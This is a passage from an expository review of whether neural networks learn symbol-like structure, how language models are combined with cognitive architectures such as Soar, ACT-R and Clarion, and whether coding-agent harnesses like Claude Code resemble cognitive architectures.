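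Whether the answer flipped depended mostly on how varied the training data was. With 200 different training examples, it almost never flipped, and with 100,000 it always did. For a network with a vocabulary of 100 words, the answer flipped 5% of the time after the network learned two patterns and 95% of the time after it learned ten. Some networks with small vocabularies first learned a statistical shortcut that worked on new examples, and developed the abstract mechanism only after much longer training.

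The network's design mattered surprisingly little. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for processing symbols, and the answers still flipped about 90% of the time or more. Even a plain multilayer perceptron without attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to train. This supports the belief that a general learning method will develop the mechanisms its tasks require. It also supports Fodor and McLaughlin, because nothing in the design guaranteed the result.

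However, the flip test is a modest standard, because it detects only which of two abstract patterns applies, and a network could represent that without a general symbol system. The small transformers also reproduced only the first of the three kinds of head. They applied the pattern by gradually rotating the vectors for A and B. It is still unknown how the perceptron applies it.

### Sensitivity to probability

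A program that follows exact rules is equally accurate whether or not its answer is a likely sentence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a language model's accuracy would depend on how likely the answer is, because language models are mainly trained to predict likely text. They tested GPT-4 on tasks with exactly one right answer.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
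|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a simple cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13 places, a shift common on the Internet. When the shift was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent but has little to do with the encoded letters. A symbolic program can switch from one shift to the other by changing one number.

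In 2024 McCoy and his colleagues repeated the tests on o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. It did much better than the models tested earlier, and usually did almost as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. But its accuracy at decoding the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. Training a model to reason had reduced the effect of probability but not eliminated it, at least in the models of that time.

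People also reason less accurately when a conclusion is hard to believe. But a person who has decoded a cipher letter by letter would be unlikely to write down a different sentence because it sounded better.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi, on which Shojaee and colleagues saw reasoning models collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), has a simple recursive solution. To move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the $n-1$ disks on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

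$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 127 moves to solve with seven disks and 1,023 with ten. The models' accuracy fell to zero by about ten disks, and they wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not carry out exact procedures reliably.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he later described as a joke paper that had gone viral. He argued that the test mistook a failure to type out the full solution for a failure to reason. Models sometimes explained the pattern and wrote that they would stop there to save space, which the automatic grader counted as a failure. When he asked for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, models wrote it correctly. He also pointed out that some versions of another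 puzzle in the study, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution.

The limit on output explains only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, the full list of moves for ten disks takes roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limit of 64,000. The list alone would first exceed the limit at 13 disks, though a model that also worked through the moves in its reasoning would run out of tokens with fewer disks.

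A small error rate per move could explain much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would solve the seven-disk puzzle in 53% of attempts ($0.995^{127}$) and the ten-disk puzzle in 0.6% ($0.995^{1023}$). Its accuracy seems to collapse even though it is no worse at any single move. This suggests that the models were unreliable rather than that they failed to understand the puzzle.

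Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment later in 2025. They had models give the Tower of Hanoi moves in stages so that they would not run out of space, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. The models did solve river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. So Lawsen was right about the river-crossing puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues were partly right about the Tower of Hanoi.

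In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Each call to the model received the current position and the strategy and proposed only the next move, and a vote among several calls decided each move. The model could apply the rule reliably when a conventional program kept track of the position and caught the errors. Claude Fable 5.2's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also required far more exact symbol manipulation than solving the tower with ten disks, and there too software checked every step. These successes are evidence against a general inability to handle symbols, but they don't show how long the newest models could follow a rule without such help.

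### Approximate symbols

If trained models contain something like symbols, it is puzzling that the probability of the text affects their answers. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, suggest that the symbols are real but approximate. They tested whether networks learn tensor product representations on their own. (Smolensky, who invented these representations, is one of the researchers.)

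Their most detailed test used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, short computer programs and grammatical changes to sentences. They replaced the vectors the model had computed for the input with vectors from a tensor product formula fitted to approximate them. The model's accuracy then fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on average.

The formula also let the researchers edit the model's representation of a sentence. They took the representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted the vectors for "polite" describing the object, and added those for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the method worked 90.3% of the time.

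To check that the formula had not simply stored a separate vector for every word in every position, the researchers fitted it to data in which certain words never appeared in certain roles. It still predicted those missing combinations far better than chance in every domain except arithmetic. This is much stronger evidence of general structure than the heads for ABA and ABB, but the tasks used artificial sentences and short problems, and the researchers had to supply the list of possible roles. The formula also doesn't explain how the model computes the representations it describes.

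In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct a complicated sentence from the vector GPT-OSS-20b computes for the full stop at its end. The network reproduced 71% of sentences perfectly from the model's own vectors and 96% from the formula's approximations of them. The approximations apparently worked better because they had the same structure with less noise, which suggests that the formula differs from the model at least partly by leaving out noise.

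Structured representations do not guarantee that a network can handle new combinations. In earlier studies, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build structured representations only for combinations in its training data. That would fit Li and Webb's finding that variety matters so much, but nobody has yet confirmed the suggestion in large models.

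McCoy and colleagues take a position between the two sides of the older debate. Editing a model's symbols changes what it does, so they are more than the loose description that many connectionists took them to be. But the model does not implement a symbol system exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn could treat a network as mere hardware only if psychologists could fully explain its thinking in terms of symbols. A purely symbolic account of GPT-4's cipher decoding would not explain its most distinctive errors, which depend on how probable the answer is.

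These findings show that networks can learn symbol-like structure, which weakens the argument that it must be innate in humans. Children may not learn it the same way, however. Language models train on trillions of words, written by people who already use grammar and logic, while a child hears perhaps 10 to 100 million words.

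## What happens when language models are put inside cognitive architectures

In a 2018 journal survey, Kotseruba and Tsotsos expected deep learning to play some part in future cognitive architectures, although few used it at the time. Their forecast has come true in academic research. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers connected language models to Soar, ACT-R and Clarion, mostly to supply knowledge that people used to write by hand. The resulting systems are still prototypes, tested on simulated kitchens, puzzles and a factory decision, usually with language models that are now well out of date. Researchers have seldom given the same tasks to a language model alone.

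### Ways to connect the two

*Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI* (Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023) describes the main designs. Its running example is a phone assistant that helps blind people get around. Suppose a user asks when the next bus to downtown leaves. The language model turns the question into symbols and suggests searching for buses to "downtown". The architecture's declarative memory records that by "downtown" this user means the workplace on weekdays and the gym at weekends, and that today is Saturday. A production rule combines these facts and the result goes into the next prompt, so the language model searches for buses to the gym.

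In that design, the language model runs the task and the architecture advises it. The other designs give the language model different jobs.

| Design | Job of the language model | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised model | Runs the task, with facts and rules from the architecture | Gets guidance at each step of its reasoning | The architecture can react but not plan |
| Senses and speech | Turns images and text into symbols, and symbols into words or actions | No need to train a separate recogniser for each task | The other modules gain little |
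| Source of memories | Also fills declarative and procedural memory | Saves writing knowledge by hand | False facts and biases spread through the system |
| Simulator | Predicts what would follow from an action | The agent can look ahead and backtrack | One early mistake can spoil the whole plan |
| Society of agents | Powers some of many small agents that compete and cooperate | Other agents can cover for one that fails | How the agents should coordinate is an open question |
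| Two levels | Acts as intuition beneath a level of explicit rules, as in Clarion | Rules drawn from its successes help explain decisions | Relies heavily on the language model |

Romero and colleagues tested parts of these designs with ChatGPT. When they asked it to turn a description of a street into symbols, most of the relations were sensible, but it placed a clock tower to the left of the street instead of in the background. It also wrote an ACT-R rule for avoiding bus transfers when it is snowing and traffic is heavy. The rule had the right conditions but redundantly stored two search settings in an extra place. These are single examples, so the advantages and drawbacks in the table are argued rather than measured.

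They also pointed out that writing one good rule is easier than keeping a large set of rules consistent, and that a language model still needs the architecture to choose between competing rules and carry them out.

### A Soar agent that checks the answers

Soar's developers have mainly used language models as a source of knowledge about tasks, an approach they set out in Kirk, Wray and Laird (2024), in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*. The best-tested system comes from Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*. It controls a simulated robot with one arm. An earlier version of the agent had to ask a person for the goal of each task, but this one asks GPT-3 and checks the answer before acting. (Unlike the transformer that Laird and colleagues proposed to train inside Soar,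 GPT-3 stays outside the architecture and does not change.)

Suppose a user tells the robot to tidy the kitchen, and it sees a mug in the dish rack.

1. The agent puts the task and the object into a prompt, and GPT-3 returns several possible goals.
2. The agent simulates what would happen if it used each one. One goal puts the mug in a cabinet, but the robot can't see a cabinet. Another requires moving the dish rack, which the robot can't grab.
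3. For each failed goal, the agent sends GPT-3 a correction, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet", and gets new suggestions.
4. GPT-4 receives a numbered list of the goals that passed and picks the most reasonable one.
5. The agent asks the user whether the goal is for the mug to be in the cupboard and the cupboard closed. The user says yes.
6. The agent plans a series of actions that reaches the goal, and Soar turns the result of the planning into new rules. The next time the robot finds a mug in the dish rack, it can put it away without planning or asking anyone.

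Kirk and colleagues compared this method, called STARS, with an agent that prompted GPT-3 in the same way but did not check the answers. They ran each version with and without the user's help in step 5.

| Task | Objects | Completed without help: prompting alone | Completed without help: STARS | Words the user needed for full completion: prompting alone | Words the user needed for full completion: STARS |
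|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise an office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

Collecting more answers from GPT-3 without checking them did not help. Checking and repairing them raised completion to 77.5%, 77.8% and 64.3%, and having GPT-4 choose among the remaining goals accounted for the rest of the improvement. STARS used three to six times as many tokens as prompting alone, but once the agent had learned a task with the user's help, it completed the task again without the language model.

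The robot couldn't have used most of the raw answers, including 85% of those for the office. Some failed only because the agent's own language parser could not understand them, so part of the problem was in the architecture. Missing information also lowered the kitchen result, because the robot could not tell clean mugs from dirty ones. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, completion rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

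This is good evidence that checking helped a Soar agent use GPT-3. Kirk and colleagues did not compare their agent with robots that a language model controls directly, because those robots learn sequences of actions, whereas their agent learns goals. A current model that could see the room would probably suggest fewer nonexistent cabinets, so checking would help less, but learning each task permanently would still help as much. Work on this kind of agent has been slow. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a similar Soar robot that would check a language model's answers against what it knows of its surroundings, but reports that little of that integration had been done.

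### Language models that write production rules

Soar makes the rules itself in STARS, but in *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) language models write Soar rules directly, for puzzles about measuring water. For example, a puzzle might be to measure exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. The shortest solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, refill the small jug and use it to top up the large one, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug. A Soar program for this needs rules that propose filling, emptying or pouring, and others that carry out each action.

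One language model writes the rules from a plain-language description of the puzzle, using Soar documentation and examples. Soar runs the rules, and a second language model, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests corrections for the next attempt.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote working rules for 55% of 100 puzzles when it had one example and no feedback. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86% with the full method, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max improved from 66% to 91%. Neither Gemini nor Qwen-Max ever succeeded without an example. Removing the critic lowered success by 23 percentage points, so running the rules and learning from the result made a large difference.

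The new rules compare less favourably with people's work. The example was a complete set of basic rules written by hand, which already solved 84% of the puzzles. The new rules solved 77% and 87% of the hardest puzzles, compared with 47% for the handwritten rules, but did slightly worse on the others. They needed less than twice the minimum number of steps on average, while the handwritten rules needed more than 3,000 times the minimum. But the handwritten rules had no strategy, and an ordinary search program would find the shortest solution quickly because there are few possibilities to check. Two jugs of 7 and 9 litres, for instance, can hold at most 80 different combinations of whole litres. Yuan and colleagues also did not test whether the language models could solve the puzzles without Soar.

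In a more modest approach, the architecture supplies the rules. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) used language models to turn a description of a type of problem into a semi-formal specification that an existing reasoning system could use to solve problems of that type.

Language models can also translate programs between architectures. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to convert a counting program between ACT-R and Soar, with six attempts in each direction. They reported initial syntax error rates of 67% and 72%. Every translation worked after experts pointed out mistakes and revised the prompts, usually over two or three rounds. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. Counting is also a standard tutorial example,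 so the models may have seen similar programs in training.

### The same task with and without rules

In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, Zhu and Simmons (2024) compared their system with an agent that received the same prompts but used GPT-4 to choose every action. Their system was a small architecture that drew on ideas from ACT-R and Soar and ran in a simulated kitchen. Whenever no rule applied, GPT-4 chose an action and wrote a general rule for similar situations. One such rule was that if the task is to slice something and the agent has no record of a suitable tool, it should first look for one. After training, the agent had 27 rules, which it used in a different kitchen without learning more.

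| Task | Successes: GPT-4 at every step | Successes: learned rules | Steps: GPT-4 at every step | Steps: learned rules | Tokens: GPT-4 at every step | Tokens: learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 54,754 | 917 |
| Slice an object | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 102,807 | 0 |
| Clear the countertops | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 18,925 | 0 |

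The clearest benefit was lower token use. The counts exclude the tokens GPT-4 used to write the rules, so the net saving grows with each reuse. The difference in accuracy comes from one search, in which GPT-4 mistook a cup for a mug. The rules were slower at clearing countertops because one of them required an empty cupboard for every object, whereas GPT-4 put several objects in the same cupboard. Zhu and Simmons could find the cause by reading the rule, and someone could fix it by changing one condition.

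The architecture also learns which of GPT-4's rules to trust. Each time a rule contributes to finishing a task, its utility $U$ changes to

$$U \leftarrow \frac{N\,U + 0.95^{\Delta}}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the agent has used the rule and $\Delta$ is how long afterwards the task ended. Rules that lead quickly to success therefore get higher scores. When several rules apply, the chance of choosing each is proportional to $e^{U}$. Because $U$ stays between 0 and 1, though, a useless rule with a utility of zero still wins at least 27% of the time against a single better rule. The scores make bad rules less common but can't eliminate them, so the system also watches for loops and has GPT-4 review the rules and delete poor ones.

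Explicit rules could in principle allow stronger guarantees than inspection or testing. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) took three small tasks, each modelled in both ACT-R and Soar, and rewrote the models by hand as state machines. A program called a model checker can then prove, for example, that a model will always finish. The researchers did not run these automatic proofs. They also left out the random element in ACT-R's memory and Soar's chunking, so the method does not yet cover an agent that keeps learning new rules.

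### Moving knowledge between rules and networks

Wu, Oltramari and colleagues, in *LLM-ACTR*, transferred knowledge the other way, from an architecture to a language model. Their ACT-R model decides whether a factory should save time in pre-assembly or in assembly. It begins with a novice's strategy and moves towards an expert's as rewards and penalties change the utility of its rules. In one run, it applied a rule that assembly is always a good place to save time. The penalty cut that rule's utility from 3 to 1.96, and ACT-R's trace recorded the change.

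In 2025, the researchers turned traces from 240 runs into a vector and added it to an early layer of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained the model further on 2,012 decisions by the ACT-R model. On new problems, the further-trained Llama had an average loss of 0.65, compared with 0.904 for the original. Guessing evenly between two options gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so the original Llama did worse than guessing and the further-trained one did only a little better, giving the correct choice a geometric mean probability of 52%.

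Most of this improvement came from the further training, and the vector added little. The "correct" choices came from the ACT-R model, not from people, so the experiment can't show that Llama became more humanlike. The transfer also loses ACT-R's most useful feature, since we can see why the ACT-R model chose assembly but not why Llama did.

Ron Sun's architecture, Clarion, aims to keep both implicit and explicit knowledge. Sun had argued that language models belong at its implicit level, which handles intuition. In *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, Killian and Sun (2025) began to put this into practice with SBERT, a neural network that turns sentences into vectors. Their method moves a window along a text and extracts short sequences of words to use in explicit rules.

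Clarion normally learns such rules from successful actions, then broadens them when they keep working and narrows them when they fail. Romero and colleagues give the example of choosing a bus route with fewer transfers when it is snowing. If that rule works, Clarion might extend it to rain, and if it fails, Clarion might restrict it to days with heavy traffic. In July 2025, Killian and Sun described ongoing experiments using their version to predict people's personalities from essays. An extracted rule can be easy to read but inaccurate about what the network does, so a convincing test would also need to measure how often the rule and the network agree.

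### Architectures built from neural parts

Another way to bring neural networks into cognitive architectures is to build the whole architecture out of them. The best-known example is Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published in 2012. It has 2.5 million simulated neurons, takes small images of digits and symbols as input, and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It can do eight tasks without any changes between them, including copying a digit, recalling a list, counting, learning which of several options gives the most reward, and completing patterns like those in an intelligence test.

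Spaun represents symbols as vectors and combines them by circular convolution:

$$(a \circledast b)_k = \sum_{j} a_j\, b_{(k-j)\bmod n}$$

Circular convolution combines two vectors of 512 numbers into another vector of 512, whereas Smolensky's tensor product would produce a table of 262,144. To store the list "three, seven", Spaun combines "first" with "three" and "second" with "seven", then adds the results. Reversing the operation for "first" gives an approximate version of "three", and another part of the network finds the closest stored symbol. Like people, Spaun makes more mistakes with longer lists and recalls the first and last items best. A circuit modelled on the brain's basal ganglia selects each action, much as production rules do in ACT-R.

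Kotseruba and Tsotsos considered Spaun's underlying design one of the most successful ways of doing symbolic reasoning with neurons, and noted that many other neural architectures did not address reasoning. But Spaun mostly does not use deep learning. Its designers calculated most of the connection weights from the operations they wanted the neurons to perform, and trained a deep network only for vision. Spaun therefore shows that neurons can implement a cognitive architecture, but not that training would produce one. Simulating one second of Spaun also took about two and a half hours of computing.

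Alexander Ororbia and Alex Kelly rely more on learning in CogNGen, a neural version of the Common Model of Cognition that they developed in 2022 and 2023. Each layer of its networks predicts the activity of the next. If $z$ is the activity of the layer making the prediction and $e$ is the error, the weights change by

$$\Delta W = \eta\, e\, z^{\top}$$

Each connection learns using only information from its two ends, whereas backpropagation has to carry errors back through the whole network. For longer-term storage, CogNGen uses vector memories related to Spaun's, which can retain an experience after a single exposure.

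Ororbia and Kelly tested CogNGen on simulated mazes, some of which required it to remember a clue or plan ahead. They found that adding the vector memories helped it learn the mazes. They later described how the other parts of the Common Model could work on the same principles, but the maze experiments tested only some of those parts. Like Spaun, CogNGen starts with none of the general knowledge that a language model gets from text, so it can't yet replace GPT-3 as a source of goals for a kitchen robot.

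## Whether language-model agents are cognitive architectures

For the most widely used agents, software companies put the language model at the centre and wrote a program around it that supplies memory and tools, whereas those prototypes added a language model to Soar or ACT-R. The companies wanted software that could do useful work, and few set out to model a mind. Yet the parts they added resemble those of a cognitive architecture: a short-term store, long-term notes, reusable procedures and a cycle that takes one step after another.

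### One software task, step by step

A language model takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing between calls. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output and adds the results to the next prompt. Developers call the software around the model a harness or scaffold. The prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) has a central loop of only 18 lines. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and most other popular agents share the same basic loop.

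Anthropic's *Agent loop* follows Claude Code through a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts.

1. Claude Code sends the model the request, some general instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a command to run the tests. Claude Code runs it and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the conversation.
2. The model asks for the contents of auth.ts and of the file containing the tests, and Claude Code supplies both.
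3. The model requests a change to auth.ts and then another test run. All three tests pass.
4. The model replies with a short report and no tool request, which ends the loop.

The model's weights, not the loop, lead an agent to look at the failures before editing the code. In Soar, rules would propose each step and the architecture would choose among the proposals.

Longer jobs need more than the loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two kinds of notes. Users write standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, and the model writes an "auto memory" for itself. Claude Code starts each session by loading CLAUDE.md and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory, whichever is shorter. It can also use skills, each a set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. It loads a short description of each skill at first, and the full text only when the model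 needs it.

The model can also delegate work to helper agents, which have their own prompts and return only a summary. *Harness Engineering* (2026) lists built-in helpers for searching code, planning a design and running tests. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the model can write a script that runs up to 16 helpers at once and 1,000 in total.

When the conversation nears the model's limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that in early 2026 this happened at about 80% of the limit in Claude Code and 90% in Codex. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of 13 coding agents and found that only one, mini-SWE-agent, had no such method. It crashes when it reaches the limit.

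Most of this structure only guides the model. CLAUDE.md is always in the prompt, but the model can fail to follow it. To prevent an action, a user can block it in the permission settings or install a hook, which is ordinary code that runs at a fixed point in the loop and can reject a tool request.

### The 2023 framework

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed a common vocabulary for such systems, known as CoALA. They started from an analogy between language models and production systems, which began as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. If $X$ is a prompt and $Y_i$ is one possible continuation, a language model applies the rule

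$$X \rightarrow X\,Y_i \quad \text{with probability } P(Y_i \mid X)$$

If $X$ is "3 + 4 =", for example, then "7" is a very probable $Y_i$ and "8" is an improbable one. Production systems became useful for modelling minds only after cognitive architectures added memory and a procedure for choosing which rule to apply. Sumers and colleagues suggested that the same additions would help language models.

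CoALA gives an agent a working memory and the same three long-term memories as Soar: episodic, semantic (for facts) and procedural. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's own code. External actions, which the framework calls grounding, affect the world or bring in information from it. Internal actions are retrieval (reading from long-term memory), reasoning (using the model to update working memory) and learning (writing to long-term memory).

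In each decision cycle, the agent plans by proposing actions, evaluating them and selecting one, and then carries out its choice. Few agents in 2023 did all of this. SayCan, a kitchen robot, scored a fixed list of 551 skills and did no other reasoning. ReAct wrote out a thought and then proposed a single action. Tree of Thoughts did propose, evaluate and select, but only on puzzles such as crosswords, and it had no long-term memory.

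It is not always obvious which parts belong to the agent. Sumers and colleagues would count a store as internal memory if only the agent can change it. Wikipedia is therefore part of the environment, while a private copy that the agent maintains is part of its memory. By that rule, Claude Code's auto memory is internal and the user's project is external, although both are files on the same computer.

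### Claude Code part by part

Claude Code fits the framework quite well, and fits the Common Model of Cognition less well.

| Part of Claude Code | Place in CoALA | Nearest part of the Common Model | Main difference from the Common Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Working memory | Working memory | Free text, with older parts summarised when space runs out |
| Saved records of past sessions | Episodic memory | Declarative memory | A new session starts without them |
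| CLAUDE.md and auto memory | Semantic memory | Declarative memory | Loads at the start, whether or not the task needs it |
| Skills | Procedural memory, explicit | Procedural memory | The model picks a skill from its description, with no learned score for how useful it has been |
| Model weights | Procedural memory, implicit | Procedural and declarative memory | Fixed during use |
| Tools | Grounding | Perception and motor control | Mostly text in and text out |
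| The loop | Decision cycle | Cognitive cycle | One pass can take minutes and request several actions |
| Helper agents | Either internal reasoning or separate agents | None | Many can run at once |

The largest gap is in learning. In the Common Model, learning updates both long-term memories as the agent runs. Claude Code can write notes, but it is no more likely to choose a procedure after it has worked fifty times unless the model or a person writes down that it worked.

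Evaluation is also hard to locate. Claude Code usually has no separate step for comparing candidate actions, so any comparison happens within the model's reasoning. In one permission mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones, but it does not look for better alternatives.

The Common Model and Claude Code both require some actions to be sequential, but for different reasons. The Common Model treats behaviour as sequential because human behaviour is sequential. Claude Code lets the language model read many files at once but makes edits one at a time, because simultaneous changes could conflict.

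### Patterns that recur and patterns that do not

Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird, who all work on Soar, took a less literal approach in 2025. They identified design patterns that separate research traditions had arrived at before transformers existed, then looked for them in language-model agents. Some were common, including the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, the division of a task into subtasks, and separate stores for different kinds of memory. Others were weak or rare. For example, older architectures often treat a decision as a commitment that lasts until the agent has a reason to reconsider it. They also compile knowledge, turning the result of slow reasoning into a fast routine, as Soar does when it learns a rule.

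The auth.ts task shows what the first of these would add. Suppose the model decides that the bug is in auth.ts and spends an hour working on that file. The decision exists only as text in the conversation. The harness doesn't record why the model made it or which test result should lead the model to reconsider it, and compaction may remove the reasons.

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 specialised systems in more detail. They rated how fully the newer systems implement each mechanism from the older ones. A score of 0 means the system has a similar idea, 3 means an event triggers the mechanism automatically, and 4 means the mechanism's use changes with experience.

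For nine of the ten architectures, at least one modern system reached 3 or 4, often by independent invention. But most of these systems were research prototypes and usually had only part of the original mechanism. Fan and Lan found separate systems that classify tool errors, try out a fix in a reversible copy of the work, or learn from failures, but none that linked these abilities. Soar links them when it resolves an impasse in a substate and stores the result as a rule. A helper agent in Claude Code resembles the substate, but the model or the user starts it, and Claude Code doesn't turn its answer into a rule.

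Fan and Lan found one combination that they had expected to be missing, in a system called GraSP. It chooses skills partly by their past success, checks each step, attempts limited repairs and makes a new plan if those fail. The ratings come from a single coder and give the best case for each mechanism, so they show what someone has managed to build but provide little evidence about what typical agents contain. They also don't show that the missing combinations would help, which Fan and Lan present as something to test.

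### Engineering without a theory of mind

A natural objection is that these agents use the vocabulary of cognitive architectures but lack their substance. ACT-R is a theory of how people think, and data can count against it. CoALA can describe an agent with no long-term memory as easily as one with three, and it leaves designers to decide which memories their application needs. Because it fits every design, it doesn't specify which one a mind must have.

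Laird, as summarised in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey, holds that most intelligent software has memory, control, and input and output, but that a cognitive architecture must also develop over time and use knowledge efficiently to perform new tasks. He excludes toolkits for building agents because they leave the important choices to their users. By these criteria, CoALA and general agent frameworks such as LangGraph are not cognitive architectures. Claude Code comes closer, because its structure stays much the same whether the task is fixing a test or searching a company's documents, and users adapt it by supplying knowledge in plain text. It meets the development requirement less well, since it improves with experience only through its notes.

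Sun set a more psychological standard in 2004. He wanted architectures to suit everyday activity in a natural environment, be compatible with what is known about evolution, capture the essential features of human behaviour and draw on many earlier theories. Claude Code does not capture those features of human behaviour and was never meant to. It can hold whole files in working memory, consult 16 helpers at once and take any length of time over a step, none of which would belong in a theory of human cognition.

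But an engineering purpose doesn't disqualify a system from being a cognitive architecture, because Soar's developers also aim mainly at capable agents. The more serious difference is in how the designs change. Claude Code has tools that let the model keep a written to-do list. Anthropic's *Todo tracking* says that these tools are now on by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones keep track of long tasks without a list. The list compensated for a weakness in particular models, whereas ACT-R's declarative memory is part of a theory of the mind, and anyone who removed it would be proposing a different theory.

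*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) defends borrowing designs from cognitive science because they are easier to interpret than arbitrary ones and researchers already know something about which problems they suit. These reasons apply whether or not the designs describe human thought. On that basis, Claude Code is a cognitive architecture in roughly the sense that Soar is one, though with less learning. It is not one in the sense that ACT-R is, because ACT-R is meant to describe human thought.

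### Taking parts away

If an agent's performance depends partly on the structure around the model, removing that structure should make the agent worse. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested this in 2023 with *Generative Agents*, a simulated town of 25 characters. Each character stored what it observed, planned its day and periodically reflected, drawing general conclusions from recent events. The researchers interviewed the characters with some of these parts switched off, and 100 people ranked the answers by believability. The researchers then converted the rankings into scores using a rating system like those used for competitive games.

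| Version of the character | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.9 |
| No reflection | 26.9 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| Answers written by a person playing the character | 23.0 |
| No observation, reflection or planning | 21.2 |

Every part of the architecture made the characters more believable. The characters had run for two simulated days with the full architecture before the interviews, so the test probably understates the effect of lacking those parts from the start. But believability is an easier standard than success at a task, and the human writers the characters beat were crowd workers.

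Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from the same year, had a measurable goal. It writes programs for skills such as fighting a zombie, checks whether they work and stores the ones that do. Without that check, it discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. With GPT-4 writing the programs, it found 5.7 times as many kinds of item as it did with GPT-3.5.

In 2025, Siru Ouyang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from memory when they gave web-browsing agents a store of lessons from the agents' earlier successes and failures. Across three models, the agents' task completion rate was 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points higher with this memory than without it.

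### The same model in different scaffolds

Sumers and colleagues foresaw that better models might need fewer external components. They imagined a future model that keeps its entire long-term memory in a very long prompt and simulates each possible action there, and a later model that does both inside the network. They thought these extremes unlikely in the near future, but expected longer prompts to make separate memories less important.

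Mingjian Jiang and colleagues tested something close to this in May 2025, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. They put as much of the relevant program as possible into the prompt and asked the model for a fix, without giving it tools or running it in a loop. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 38% of the problems this way, compared with 32% in a carefully tuned agent scaffold. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.8% with the same method. The best agents of the time scored higher, so the loop was still useful.

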